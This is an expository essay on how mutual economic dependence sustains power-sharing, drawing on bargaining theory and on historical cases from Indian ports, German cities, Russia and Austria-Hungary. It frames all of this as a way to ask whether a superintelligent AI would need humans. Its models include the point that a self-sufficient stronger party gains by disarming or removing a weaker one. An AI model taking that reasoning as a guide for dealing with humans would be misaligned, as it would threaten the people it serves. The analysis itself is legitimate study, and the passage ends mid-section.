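# Mutual economic dependence in power-sharing, and whether superintelligent AI would need humans

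## How being needed gives a group bargaining power

Two groups are mutually economically dependent when each relies on something the other supplies, such as labour, taxes, markets or soldiers. This dependence has underpinned many power-sharing settlements, which guarantee each of two or more groups a part in government or a veto over it. The stronger group could often break such a settlement, but it may not, partly because it would lose whatever the weaker group supplies.

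If settlements hold because each side needs the other, a settlement with a party that needs nothing would have to hold for some other reason. No human group has faced such a party, since even the most self-reliant ruler needs someone to grow food and carry weapons. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically every task, might be such a party if it could also maintain and expand itself without human work.

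Four terms help explain where a needed group's power comes from. A party's *dependence* on another is how much it would lose if the other stopped supplying what it supplies. Its *leverage* is its ability to get a better deal by withholding something the other side needs or by harming it. Its *fallback* is what it has left if the two reach no agreement. The *surplus* is what the two produce together beyond the sum of their fallbacks.

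### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so he treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. His rule is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. Since dependence can run both ways, he wrote it as a pair of equations:

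Pab = Dba
Pba = Dab

Power here means how much resistance from B A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere, counting the expense and trouble of switching. A builder who badly wants a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town, but would depend far less on any one lender if there were ten.

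When two parties depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other. Emerson called the difference between their dependences "power advantage" and the average "cohesion". Two casual friends and two inseparable friends may be equally balanced, but each of the inseparable friends can ask much more of the other. By the same reasoning, a settlement between two groups can be unequal and still hard for either to leave, or equal and easy to leave.

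In Emerson's main illustration, two children, A and B, are each other's only playmates and settle into rules such as taking turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, because the only change is that A now has another possible playmate. B is as good a playmate as before and wants company just as much. This is a thought experiment, but Emerson also reported experimental results that point the same way. People conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it, and less when other groups accepted them more.

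B, the weaker child, can reduce the imbalance by losing interest in the games, finding other friends, or making the friendship worth more to A, for instance by granting A status. B can also join with C, so that A must deal with them as one and can't turn to C instead. Emerson read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for such a coalition, and organised labour as an example of one.

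### Dividing the surplus

Emerson's rule gives the direction in which power moves but not the amount. He left others to measure the exact relation between wanting a thing and being able to find it elsewhere. The mathematician John Nash had already worked out a precise division for an idealised case in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He assumed two rational parties who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. He laid down conditions that any reasonable outcome should meet. The parties will not settle on one deal if another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice.

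Nash proved that only one solution meets these conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises

(A's share − A's fallback) × (B's share − B's fallback).

Bargaining theorists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point. When the two sides can pay each other in money, and each values an extra unit about the same however much they already have, the product of their gains is largest when both gain the same amount. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack can only swap objects such as a book, a pen and a knife, and the best trade by this measure is worth 12 points to Bill and 5 to Jack. But each man's points are on his own scale, so the figures do not show that Bill did better.

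Suppose A and B are dividing money. Together they produce 100, while A alone would make 40 and B alone 10. Their fallbacks total 50, which leaves a surplus of 50. They split the surplus equally, gaining 25 each, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. The product of their gains is 25 × 25, or 625. If A got 70 and B got 30, the product would fall to 30 × 20, or 600.

Now let A get better at working alone while nothing about B changes.

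| A makes alone | B makes alone | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| 88 | 10 | 2 | 89 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | none | 100 | 10, if A leaves B in peace |

In the first three rows, B does the same work and the joint product stays at 100, but B's share falls by half a unit for each additional unit A can make alone. Once A can make 90 alone, there is no surplus from working together. If A can make 100 alone, the two produce more by working apart (110) than together (100). B then gets the 10 it makes by itself if A leaves it in peace, and less if A takes its land.

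The equal split depends on Nash's assumption that both parties bargain with equal skill, and real parties differ in patience and nerve. But B is squeezed even without that assumption. In the first row, B will refuse anything below 10 and A will refuse to give up more than 60, so B could gain a lot by negotiating well. When A can make 88 alone, the range is only 10 to 12, and even the best negotiator could win B just one unit more than the equal split.

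Another of Nash's assumptions matters more for a weak party. In his 1950 model, neither side can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so each can always go back to what it makes alone. If A can seize B's land, that model no longer applies, and B's fallback is whatever A would leave it, which may be less than B had before the two met. This possibility is central to the model of bargaining between people and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026).

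### Useful, hard to replace, able to withhold

People who point out that others need them often mean only that their work is useful. In the example, B's work is useful to A throughout the first row, because it raises output from 40 to 100. Now suppose a third group, C, offers to do the same work for 12. A could then have 88 without B, so B's share drops to 11, just as if A had learned to do the work itself. The work is still as useful, but B has become replaceable, meaning that A can get B's contribution elsewhere, or make it for itself, at similar cost.

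Emerson raised the same point about social standing, asking whether people esteem physicists above plumbers because physics contributes more to society or because physicists are harder to replace. He suspected that scarcity had done most to shape such rankings over time, but he did not test this. Comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other goods than any other producer to make a given good, can also keep a group useful without making it hard to replace.

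Even a group that nobody can replace may be unable to stop work. Suppose a port's six pilots are the only people who know the channel, every ship needs them, and no one could train a substitute within the year. Their knowledge still gives them little bargaining power if the authorities jail any pilot who refuses a ship. The same is true if the pilots have no savings to live on during a strike, or if five of them will always take the ship that the sixth turns down. To withhold its work, a group has to outlast the other side and keep its own members from going back to work. Emerson's coalition matters so much because it can turn several replaceable suppliers into one that the buyer cannot bypass.

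Governments are unusually well placed to withhold trade because they control their borders and can order their firms to stop selling. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that states could use trade to make others dependent and even dominate them. Liu and Yang extend his argument in *International Power* (2025), using modern trade data and a measure of how much power a country gains from the threat to disrupt trade. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. A large economy is useful to nearly everyone who trades with it, so the American result fits the view that usefulness alone is a poor predictor of leverage.

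Liu and Yang also find that countries whose relations worsen adjust their trade to build up power before the next dispute. The parties therefore partly choose how much they depend on each other, and they put the most effort into this when they expect a dispute. This evidence comes from a working paper about states, and it applies only with caution to groups inside a state, because a minority or a workforce has no customs service to control trade and its members can rarely cut off supply by decree.

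### Withholding and harming

A strike and a riot may both win concessions, the strike by withholding something the employer wants and the riot by imposing a loss the employer would not have suffered if the rioters had never existed. The economist Thomas Schelling described the second kind of leverage in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*: "The power to hurt is bargaining power." He added that the victim must anticipate the harm and be able to avoid it by giving way, since damage that will come regardless gives the victim no reason to concede.

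In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to bargaining that involves threats. The earlier example, in which A makes 40 alone and B makes 10, shows roughly how threats change the split. If B could destroy 20 of A's output after a breakdown, at no cost to itself, A's fallback would fall to 20. The surplus would grow to 70, each side would gain 35, and B's share would rise from 35 to 45. If instead only A could do damage, by wiping out B's 10, B's share would fall to 30.

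Threats matter most when A needs nothing from B. Suppose A makes 100 alone, B makes 10, and B can destroy 30 of what A makes. A fight would leave A with 70 and B with 10, while peace leaves 110 between them. Avoiding the fight is therefore worth 30, and splitting that equally gives A 85 and B 25. B gets 15 more than it makes, even though it supplies nothing A wants. If A's retaliation would destroy everything B has, B still gets 20 and A gets 90. Both results assume that A believes the threat, which is a strong assumption when carrying it out would ruin B.

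So a party with no needs may still have reason to bargain if someone can hurt it. But being needed and being able to do harm give the stronger side opposite interests in the weaker side's survival. If A makes 40 alone and 65 with B, A would lose 25 if B disappeared, so it has a reason to keep B alive and working. If A makes 100 alone and pays B to keep the peace, A would gain 15 if B disappeared, so it has a standing reason to disarm or remove B whenever it can do so at little loss to itself.

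### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

The divisions so far assume that each side's fallback stays the same, but fallbacks change. Suppose A makes 40 alone today and both sides know that it will soon make 88. A can promise B its current share of 35 for good, but once A is stronger it will want to renegotiate towards 11, and without an outside enforcer B has little reason to believe the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that it can lead to war even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly, because the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept" later and may prefer to fight while it still can. Powell found the same mechanism in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, and in each case large,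 fast shifts in power created the danger.

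## Minority traders in Indian ports and Jewish lenders in German cities

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim merchants dominated the sea trade between India and the Middle East. In late medieval Germany, Jews did most of the professional moneylending. Both groups were minorities who provided services their neighbours needed, and those neighbours could have overpowered them. The Muslim merchants stayed hard to replace for close to a thousand years, while the Jewish lenders became much easier to replace after 1517, but only in the parts of Germany that turned Protestant. Economists can therefore compare cities in those areas with cities where the lenders remained hard to replace.

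### Why Hindus could not take over the ocean trade

Neighbours have often turned on trading minorities, including the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa. The political economist Saumitra Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, tried to explain why Muslims in India's medieval ports fared better. In his model, a town contains locals and outsiders, and the outsiders can leave more easily because they have contacts elsewhere. In each period everyone decides whether to stay, whether to produce something for exchange, and whether to attack anyone they meet.

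Being able to leave makes outsiders more tempting victims if they compete with locals, but protects them if they supply something locals need. When outsiders and locals sell the same thing, a strong local who attacks an outsider takes his property and also scares off a competitor. He gains less by attacking a weak local, who has nowhere else to go and will still be competing next year. When outsiders sell something that makes the locals' own goods more valuable, an attack drives them away, and the locals have to pay more for whatever only the outsiders could supply.

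Jha argued that peace can last a long time if the two groups supply complementary things and neither can easily copy or seize what makes the other useful. Land and machines are a poor basis for peace because a stronger group can take them. Craft skills are safer, but neighbours can eventually learn them. The groups also need a peaceful way to share the gains. A small minority with no competitors can charge high prices and grow rich, and in a bad year its neighbours may prefer seizing that wealth to trading with the minority later.

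Muslim merchants met these conditions because of the pilgrimage to Mecca. Pilgrims from across the Islamic world arrived there at the same time each year, creating what was then the world's largest textile market. Non-Muslims could not enter the city. Hindus could not steal the merchants' contacts, and building a rival network of the same size would have cost far too much. On land, Hindus could avoid this problem by moving goods in short stages through a chain of local traders, but most sea routes could not be divided this way.

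Any Muslim could follow the pilgrimage routes, even a recent convert with no relatives in trade. If the merchants in a port charged too much, others could move in and bring prices down. Hindus depended heavily on Muslim merchants as a group but much less on any one of them. Emerson had pointed out that weak parties gain power by combining, but the port merchants seem to have been safer partly because they competed with one another, which left more of the surplus to their neighbours.

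People at the time understood the bargain. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed many of its people. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted a Muslim trader from Hormuz land to settle in the neighbouring port. In 1528 a Muslim cleric on the south-western Malabar coast found it remarkable that Hindu chieftains treated Muslims so well when Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population, and he attributed this to their trade.

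### Riots after the trade had gone

The Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498, and by the early eighteenth century European competition had ended Muslim dominance of the ocean trade. If economic need alone had kept the peace, the old ports should then have become as violent as other towns. Jha tested this using newspaper and official records of Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950. He counted a town as a medieval port if it traded directly overseas before the eighteenth century without depending on Europeans. He compared the 59 towns that qualified with 476 others, including some at natural harbours.

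| | Medieval ports | All other towns | Other towns at natural harbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 476 | 53 |
| Towns with any riot, 1850–1950 | 10% | 42% | 17% |
| Average riots per town | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The ports were poorer than the other towns and slightly more mixed in religion, and researchers usually associate both with more violence. But they were also mostly on the coast, which may have been calmer for other reasons. Comparing the ports with the harbour towns helps check this, and the gap between those two groups is much smaller. The harbour towns' average of 0.93 riots is misleading, because the variation Jha reports is so wide that a single town must have had at least 30 of the group's roughly 49 riots. Nine of the 53 harbour towns had at least one riot, against six of the 59 ports, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

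The case for the ports therefore depends on closer comparisons. Jha used statistical models to compare ports with towns that resembled them in location, exposure to natural disasters and other features. The ports had about 20 per cent as many riots as the other towns after he allowed for geography, and 29 per cent as many after he also allowed for medieval trade, crafts and politics. They were also roughly 24 percentage points less likely to have had any riot, or 19 points less likely when he looked only at towns within 100 kilometres of the coast.

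Merchants might have settled in places whose people were already tolerant. To account for this, Jha used natural harbours as an instrument, something that influenced where trade took place but probably had no other effect on later riots. Monsoon storms forced medieval ships to shelter in inlets. He mapped ponds and streams near the modern coast that would once have opened onto the sea, and found that 81 per cent of the medieval ports had such a harbour. These harbours did not predict where ports stood in 1907.

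Using only the differences in trade that came from harbours, he again estimated fewer riots in the ports, but with wide margins of error. Four of his six estimates for the number of riots are statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, a lenient threshold, or better, but only one of the six for whether a town had any riot is. These estimates show no sign that merchants chose peaceful towns, but they are too imprecise to rule this out.

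Other comparisons support his explanation more firmly. Overseas ports of the colonial period were no more peaceful than other towns, so ships and foreigners alone do not seem to produce tolerance. Thirteen medieval ports had silted up by 1901 and could no longer receive ocean-going ships, but they were still less prone to riots by a similar margin. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslim networks, tended to have more riots than similar towns. Towns where the Mughal emperors had set up mints had about twice as many riots as similar towns. The mint towns had been rich, but Hindus and Muslims there had probably competed for the court's favour.

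The difference shrank after India became independent. Between 1950 and 1995 the medieval ports still had only about 40 per cent as many riots as similar towns in the same state. Partition had moved nearly 18 million people, and some towns had lost most of their minorities, which complicates comparison with the earlier period. Most of the ports had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995.

### How German Christians became lenders

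Jewish lenders in Germany owed much of their position to the Catholic Church's ban on Christians lending at interest. A church council in 1215 barred Jews only from charging excessive interest, which in effect allowed them to charge a moderate rate. Jews were also much more likely than Christians to be able to read and work with numbers, and city guilds kept them out of many other trades. Moneylending and insurance make up 71 per cent of the occupations that a standard reference work on Jewish communities records for Jews in German cities from 1350 to 1519.

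Some Christians also lent money. Italian bankers held special licences, and rich families such as the Fuggers disguised the interest they charged. But the ban kept most Christians out of lending. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, studied what happened when the ban loosened. Martin Luther disapproved of interest but made allowances for it in practice, and John Calvin defended it in most circumstances. Protestant reformers also promoted schooling, which gave more Christians the skills needed for lending. Catholic authorities hardened their opposition, and the catechism that followed the Council of Trent compared usury to murder.

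So lenders in Protestant cities faced new competitors, while those in Catholic cities mostly did not. In the long manuscript of their study, first circulated in 2016, Becker and Pascali followed 1,298 cities over four centuries, two before the Reformation and two after. For each city and century, they recorded whether anyone had killed or expelled Jews. They classed a city as Protestant or Catholic by the religion of its ruler in 1546.

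Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Among cities that had Jewish lenders before the Reformation and lived mainly from trade, the share with a killing or expulsion in a given century rose from about 30 to 40 per cent in Protestant cities after the Reformation, and fell from about 40 to 10 per cent in Catholic ones. The difference between a 10-point rise and a 30-point fall is 40 points on these rounded figures (Becker and Pascali put it close to 50). Comparing changes removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two sets of cities, such as size or a long history of hostility. The method assumes that, without the Reformation, both sets would have changed in the same way. Their shares changed in roughly the same way between the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, which supports that assumption.

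The effect was much smaller across all 1,298 cities. Persecution became 5.2 percentage points more likely in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones (standard error 1.8 points). This is still large compared with the average rate of killings or expulsions, which was 13 per cent of city-centuries. Among the 791 cities that had a Jewish community before the Reformation, the estimate was 7.8 points, compared with an average of 20 per cent.

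These figures are relative and do not show a steady rise in Protestant violence. Persecution in Germany declined over the whole period. It kept falling in Catholic cities, but in Protestant cities it rose in the sixteenth century before falling in the seventeenth. Much of the gap between Protestant and Catholic trading cities comes from how quickly persecution fell in the Catholic ones.

The Reformation changed more than lending, and Luther wrote a pamphlet calling for people to burn synagogues and expel the Jews. If religious hatred alone had driven the change, it should have appeared whether or not a city's Jews had been lenders. Becker and Pascali found a relative increase of 14.7 points in the 328 cities with evidence of Jewish lending before 1500, but only 1.7 points in the other 970, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The shift was, if anything, larger under Calvinist rulers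 than under Lutheran ones, although Calvin was less openly hostile to Jews and more tolerant of interest. This difference was rarely statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence against the pamphlet as an explanation. Allowing for schools, wars or city size barely changed the overall estimate.

They looked for the same change in printed books, using a text classifier to pick out titles that were probably anti-Jewish from a catalogue of 88,457 German and Latin books published between 1450 and 1600. After the Reformation, the share of such titles rose by about 0.3 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, about as much as the average share itself. Only about a hundred cities printed enough books to be useful, so the estimate is imprecise, but the titles show hostility even in places that had no Jews left to attack.

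### Does tolerance outlive need?

Muslims in the old ports were safer than Muslims elsewhere for more than two centuries after Europeans took over the ocean trade, whereas Jewish lenders in Protestant cities lost ground within a century. The difference may depend partly on who replaced them. Europeans took most of the trade from the Muslim merchants, so the merchants' Hindu neighbours lost a supplier without gaining much reason to drive out a competitor. In Protestant Germany, the neighbours themselves became the new lenders. In Jha's model, neighbours who no longer need a minority lose a reason for restraint, but competing with it gives them a reason to attack. Neither study tests this explanation, though it would predict the high number of riots in the Mughal mint towns.

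The contrast may also be less sharp than it looks. Jha's records of riots begin in 1850, about 150 years after Muslim dominance ended, so they show that the ports were still more peaceful than other towns long afterwards, but not whether they grew more violent when the trade collapsed. Becker and Pascali's data cover the period of the change they studied. They also counted expulsions, which a ruler could order, whereas Jha counted clashes between crowds.

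Jha's explanation is that the ports built local institutions while the trade was still valuable, and that these institutions outlasted it. He uses "institutions" to mean organisations and the habits and expectations that support them. Merchant guilds in Gujarat and Malabar organised boycotts and joint petitions when a powerful person threatened either religious group. Hindus and Muslims went into business together. Muslim traders paid commercial taxes and donated to water projects and even Hindu temples.

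Some of these institutions also kept the groups from competing. Craftsmen often took apprentices only from their own community. In many ports, Hindus who sailed overseas lost their caste, which left overseas trade to Muslims. In Gujarat this rule became common only when Muslim dominance was already declining, and Jha suggests that people may have adopted it in response to growing competition. If so, the townspeople were partly choosing to preserve their need for each other.

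The Bohras, a Muslim trading community descended from Gujarati Hindus who converted in the eleventh century, show how such an arrangement can last. Their religious leader has wide authority over their working lives. One member recalled that his brother, who ran a failing hardware shop in Mombasa, asked permission to sell food instead and obeyed when the leader refused. Bohras often work in trades that caste Hindus tend to avoid, such as hardware and leather. They have also long paid for clinics that serve non-Bohras.

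Their leadership left Ahmadabad around 1657 to escape religious persecution, and from 1787 it was based for long periods in Surat, a medieval port less than 140 miles away. Ahmadabad had grown up around a Muslim court, and Hindu and Muslim weavers there worked for the same patrons. The two cities have had similar proportions of Muslims in recent times. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting in which more than 324 people died. Surat, which a newspaper later called an "oasis of peace", saw far less violence.

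A 2005 survey of urban households suggests that the pattern extends beyond Surat. In districts whose main town was a medieval port, Muslims made up about 18 per cent of the urban population but close to 40 per cent of small traders. Elsewhere, urban Muslims were more likely to be artisans or labourers. Muslims in the port districts were also about as wealthy as their neighbours, and seven percentage points less likely than other urban Muslims to report a lot of conflict where they lived.

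These figures also weaken the claim that tolerance outlived need. Hindus and Muslims in the ports no longer depend on each other for ocean shipping, but they still seem to do different kinds of work and to trade with each other. It is hard to separate the effect of institutions on peace from that of this newer dependence, especially since Jha argues that the institutions helped to create it. The ports also did not all have the same institutions. Jha found no evidence of medieval inter-religious organisations in the ports of the south-eastern coast, so no single organisation can explain the whole pattern.

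Institutions seem to matter most where the state gives little protection. A medieval port was about eight percentage points less likely to have a riot between 1850 and 1950 for each century less it had spent under Muslim rule. Jha interprets this to mean that Muslim traders under Hindu rulers had more reason to build local safeguards, while those under Muslim rulers could rely on the government.

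German Jews had a narrower arrangement. They often paid special taxes to the local ruler in return for protection. This shared the gains from lending with the person best able to attack them, but did little for ordinary townspeople. It also gave the ruler a reason to allow occasional violence, so that he could charge more for stopping it. Becker and Pascali did not measure local institutions like those in the Indian ports, so it is a guess that Jews in Protestant cities would have been safer with such institutions.

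Hostility can last as long as tolerance. Becker and Pascali found that in late nineteenth-century Prussia, more than 350 years after the Reformation, anti-Semitic parties won a larger share of the vote in Protestant counties than in Catholic ones. Jews also held a smaller share of banking in the Protestant counties. The economic change of the sixteenth century had lasting effects that put Jews in more danger.

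### When people attacked the lenders they needed

Both studies suggest that a minority is safer when its work complements the majority's. The Russian Empire is a difficult case for that view. In the Pale of Settlement, the western region where the empire allowed Jews to live, Jews accounted for over half of the moneylending and nearly nine-tenths of the grain trade in an average locality. Mobs attacked them in three main waves of pogroms, even though peasants and townspeople relied on them for credit and food and no new group of competitors had appeared.

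Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, divided the Pale of Settlement into a grid and traced pogroms, harvests and political crises from 1800 to 1927. Waves of pogroms broke out when bad harvests coincided with political turmoil, such as a lost war, a revolution or the assassination of a tsar, but neither was enough alone. The famine of 1891, the worst in the Russian Empire in this period, came at a time of political stability and set off no pogroms.

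The violence was also concentrated where people depended on Jews most. In an average year, a grid square had a 0.5 per cent chance of a pogrom. When a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided with political turmoil, the chance was about zero where Jews had the smallest share of lending and grain trading, and 12.5 per cent where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. Grosfeld and colleagues found no such pattern for Jews in other occupations, including trade in goods unrelated to farming.

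Their explanation is based on debt. Suppose a peasant cannot repay a loan after a failed harvest. The lender could take his cow, worth 20, or let the debt run on and keep a customer who brings in 5 a year. If the lender expects ten more years of business, waiting earns him more than taking the cow. If war or revolution might ruin the peasant or take him away next spring, the lender will want the cow now. According to *Political and economic drivers of pogroms*, a VoxEU column by the same researchers, lenders commonly postponed or forgave debts after bad harvests in calm times. In turmoil they could no longer count on future business, and debtors who expected demands for repayment they could not meet turned to violence.

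This is another commitment problem, like the one Fearon described between states. The peasant would gain from promising to keep borrowing and repaying for years, but in a revolution the lender has little reason to believe him. The researchers claim only that the mechanism is consistent with their evidence. It fits better than two common alternatives. If the majority had blamed Jews for every misfortune, a Jew's occupation should not have mattered. If the mobs had mainly wanted loot, they should also have attacked during the famine of 1891 and gone after Jewish traders in other goods, who seem to have been no poorer.

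The study has no factor outside people's control, like the Indian harbours or the Reformation, that determined where Jews became lenders. Jews might have been more likely to take up lending in places already hostile to them, but Grosfeld and colleagues tested for this using records of earlier anti-Jewish violence and thought it unlikely. They also regard widespread anti-Semitism as a precondition for the pogroms, so the debt mechanism explains when and where violence broke out but not why its victims were Jews.

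Jha's model allows for such cases. In a bad year, people can care more about surviving the winter than about next year's trade, which puts even a useful minority at risk. The Russian evidence also ties the danger to the very service that people needed. A lender's departure may free some of his customers from debt just when they most need credit, whereas a shipowner's customers usually lose when he leaves.

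German cities with Jewish lenders also had a violent record. Over the four centuries that Becker and Pascali studied, killings or expulsions occurred in 27.5 per cent of city-centuries where Jews had been lenders before 1500, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. They attribute this partly to lending cities being larger and having more Jewish residents, while many of the other cities had no Jewish community before 1500. Even so, being needed did not keep the lenders safe. Expulsions were often temporary, and a ruler who had driven a community out might invite it back a few years later.

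## Austria and Hungary, 1867–1918: shared taxes, markets and recruits

Hungary, unlike the Muslim merchants and Jewish lenders, had a parliament that could refuse taxes or soldiers until it got better terms. In 1867 Franz Joseph, who ruled as emperor in Vienna and as king in Hungary, agreed to divide his empire into two self-governing states. One was Hungary, and the other was the rest of his lands, usually called Austria, which stretched from the Alps through Bohemia to what is now western Ukraine. The settlement, known as the Compromise, lasted until 1918. It put the economic terms in writing, and the two states renegotiated most of them every ten years.

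### How Hungary got its terms

After losing a war in 1859, Franz Joseph tried to impose new constitutions on the whole empire, and many Hungarians responded by refusing to pay taxes. *Unteilbar und untrennbar?* (Schmied-Kowarzik, 2010), a history of the economic negotiations between the two halves of the empire, describes how the shortage of money forced him to summon the Hungarian parliament in 1865. The talks made no progress until Prussia routed his army at Königgrätz the following year. Fearing that the empire would fall apart, he insisted on keeping control of foreign policy and the army and conceded almost everything else. The Hungarians, led by Ferenc Deák, helped him by asking for no more after his defeat than they had before it.

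Franz Joseph agreed to share power after the tax strike and the lost war made it harder for him to hold Hungary by force. He had needed Russian troops to put down a Hungarian revolution in 1849, and in 1866 he could not count on being able to put down another. Trade alone had not been enough to make him share power. Vienna had abolished the tariff border with Hungary at the start of the 1850s, while it was ruling the country by decree, so the two economies had already relied on each other for well over a decade.

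Under the Compromise, the two halves shared a foreign minister, a war minister and a finance minister who handled only the costs of diplomacy and defence. Each parliament sent 60 delegates to approve the joint budget, and the two delegations met separately and communicated in writing. The king alone commanded the army, but according to *Toward a National Hungarian Army*, Hungary's parliament controlled recruitment, supply and quartering within the kingdom. The drafters of the Compromise deliberately kept the wording on the army unclear, which helped them reach agreement in 1867 but led their successors to fight over its meaning.

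### Who paid for what

The two halves divided their joint costs by a percentage called the quota. Suppose the joint budget came to 150 million and customs duties covered 50 million. Hungary first paid 2 million of the remaining 100 million for the Military Frontier, a border district it took over from 1872. Austria then paid 70 per cent of the other 98 million and Hungary paid 30 per cent, or 29.4 million, bringing its total to 31.4 million.

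| Period | Austria's share | Hungary's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1868–1871 | 70% | 30% |
| 1872–1897 | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| From the next settlement to 1907 | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| From 1907 | 63.6% | 36.4% |

The renewals of 1878 and 1887 did not change the quota. Chest of Books' *Austria Hungary Part 2* gives Austria's quota for the following period as 66 46/49 per cent, which was 65.6 per cent of the total after Hungary's 2 per cent payment.

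Hungary's rising share does not mean that it was losing bargaining power, because until at least 1887 both sides accepted that each should pay according to its wealth. They measured wealth by tax receipts but never agreed on which taxes to count. In 1867 Hungary proposed to pay 25 per cent and Austria asked for 31. In 1887 Hungary offered 30 and Austria wanted 34. Each half argued about how much the other ought to pay without asking what the union was worth to itself. Schmied-Kowarzik considers the quota more a matter of prestige than a central economic question.

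The quota also left out some large payments. Producers paid the taxes on sugar, beer and spirits to their own government and passed the cost on to their customers. Since Austria sold far more of these goods to Hungary than it bought, Hungarian consumers in effect paid taxes to Vienna. Austria thought a 30 per cent quota too low for Hungary and accepted it only because of this extra income. Until 1878 Hungary also paid 30 per cent of the tax refunds for exporters, most of whom were Austrian. In some years it spent more on sugar refunds than it collected in sugar tax.

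### Grain, factories and credit

Hungary mainly exported farm products, while Austria had more industry and capital. In the 1870s Austrian manufacturers wanted high tariffs against foreign competitors, while Hungary wanted free trade because it bought manufactured goods and sold grain abroad. In 1878 Austria and Hungary agreed to raise tariffs on manufactures, though by less than Austria had asked. They also raised duties on coffee, tea and other luxuries. Austrians consumed over 80 per cent of these, but the revenue reduced what both halves had to pay towards joint costs, so Hungary got about 30 per cent of the benefit.

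American, Russian and Romanian grain then began to threaten Hungarian farmers, and Hungary also came to support protection. The tariffs of 1882 and 1887 raised duties on both farm products and manufactures. They protected Hungarian farmers and Austrian factories from foreign competition, but Austrian townspeople paid more for bread and Hungarian buyers paid more for cloth and machinery. Each half became harder for the other to replace, partly because both governments had taxed foreign goods. Hindu traders' dependence on Muslim partners to reach Mecca, by contrast, was not a policy choice.

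Austria also had some leverage through credit. A private bank in Vienna issued the empire's banknotes, and in the early 1870s it withheld branches and loans from Hungary to make the Hungarian parliament recognise its monopoly. Hungary started planning its own bank. The Vienna stock market crash of 1873 ruined the plan, but Hungary kept threatening to found one. In 1878 the two sides turned the Vienna bank into a joint bank. Hungary gained a say over the bank's charter and formal recognition of its right to found its own bank when the charter ran out, but Austrians kept a majority on the governing council.

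Economic historians disagree with the nationalists in each half who claimed that the other half was exploiting theirs. John Komlos argued in *The Habsburg Monarchy as a Customs Union* (1983) that free trade between the halves made only a modest difference to either economy. He thought Hungary gained more than Austria, largely because Austrian investors moved their money there after the crash of 1873. David Good, in *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984), described regional markets that were becoming more integrated until the war. After 1870 income per head rose by about 1.3 per cent a year in Hungary and by less than 1 per cent in Austria. This is consistent with the union helping Hungary, the poorer half, to catch up, although Hungary might have grown quickly without it.

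If Komlos is right, the two halves depended on each other less than their politicians believed. But an agreement with a small average benefit can still matter a great deal to the people who decide whether to keep it. Large landowners, who dominated Hungary's parliament, were among those who benefited most from high grain prices. A sudden break would also have hurt both halves more than a comparison of long-run growth suggests, because farms and factories would have lost customers long before they found new ones.

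### Keeping the market open after the talks failed

The renewal of the economic terms, due at the end of 1897, tested how much the two halves wanted the union. The governments failed to agree on a new quota that spring and decided to extend the old terms for a year. By then German-speaking deputies were blocking all business in the Austrian parliament over decrees that the prime minister, Kasimir Badeni, had issued in April to give Czech a larger role in the Bohemian administration. They kept this up until he left office in November.

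Austria could now extend the union only by emergency decree, and Hungary's leaders could not accept a decree in place of a vote by the Austrian parliament. So in January 1898 they passed a Hungarian law that kept the union going for at least another year. Schmied-Kowarzik treats the failed renewal as part of a crisis that brought the monarchy close to collapse. Yet both governments worked around their own constitutional objections rather than put customs posts between them. This is the best evidence that dependence helped to hold the settlement together.

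Austria and Hungary reached a full agreement again in 1907. *Austria and Hungary*, a cable in the Gisborne Times that year, reported that a ten-year commercial treaty would replace the customs union. Formally, they were becoming two countries that had agreed to trade freely. They also set up a tribunal to settle disputes about the common customs area, according to Szávai's study of whether economic forces contributed to the monarchy's end (*Volt-e szerepe a gazdasági tényezőnek az Osztrák-Magyar Monarchia felbomlásában?*).

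### Recruits against votes

The most serious dispute was over the army. By 1903 the war ministry wanted more men, but it legally needed the Hungarian parliament's consent to raise them in Hungary, which had about two-fifths of the monarchy's population. The opposition in Budapest blocked the increase and demanded that Hungarian regiments take their orders in Hungarian instead of German. *Language as a political issue* (Kardum and Gajski, 2012) traces the demand to the great landowners in parliament and argues that granting it would have split the army in two.

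Hungarian nationalists found the army's use of German commands humiliating. *Hungary* (1905), an English-language paper published in Budapest, complained that recruits never saw their country's arms or colours and needed German for even the most junior promotion. Franz Joseph refused to change the language because command of a single army was one of the two powers he had insisted on keeping in 1867.

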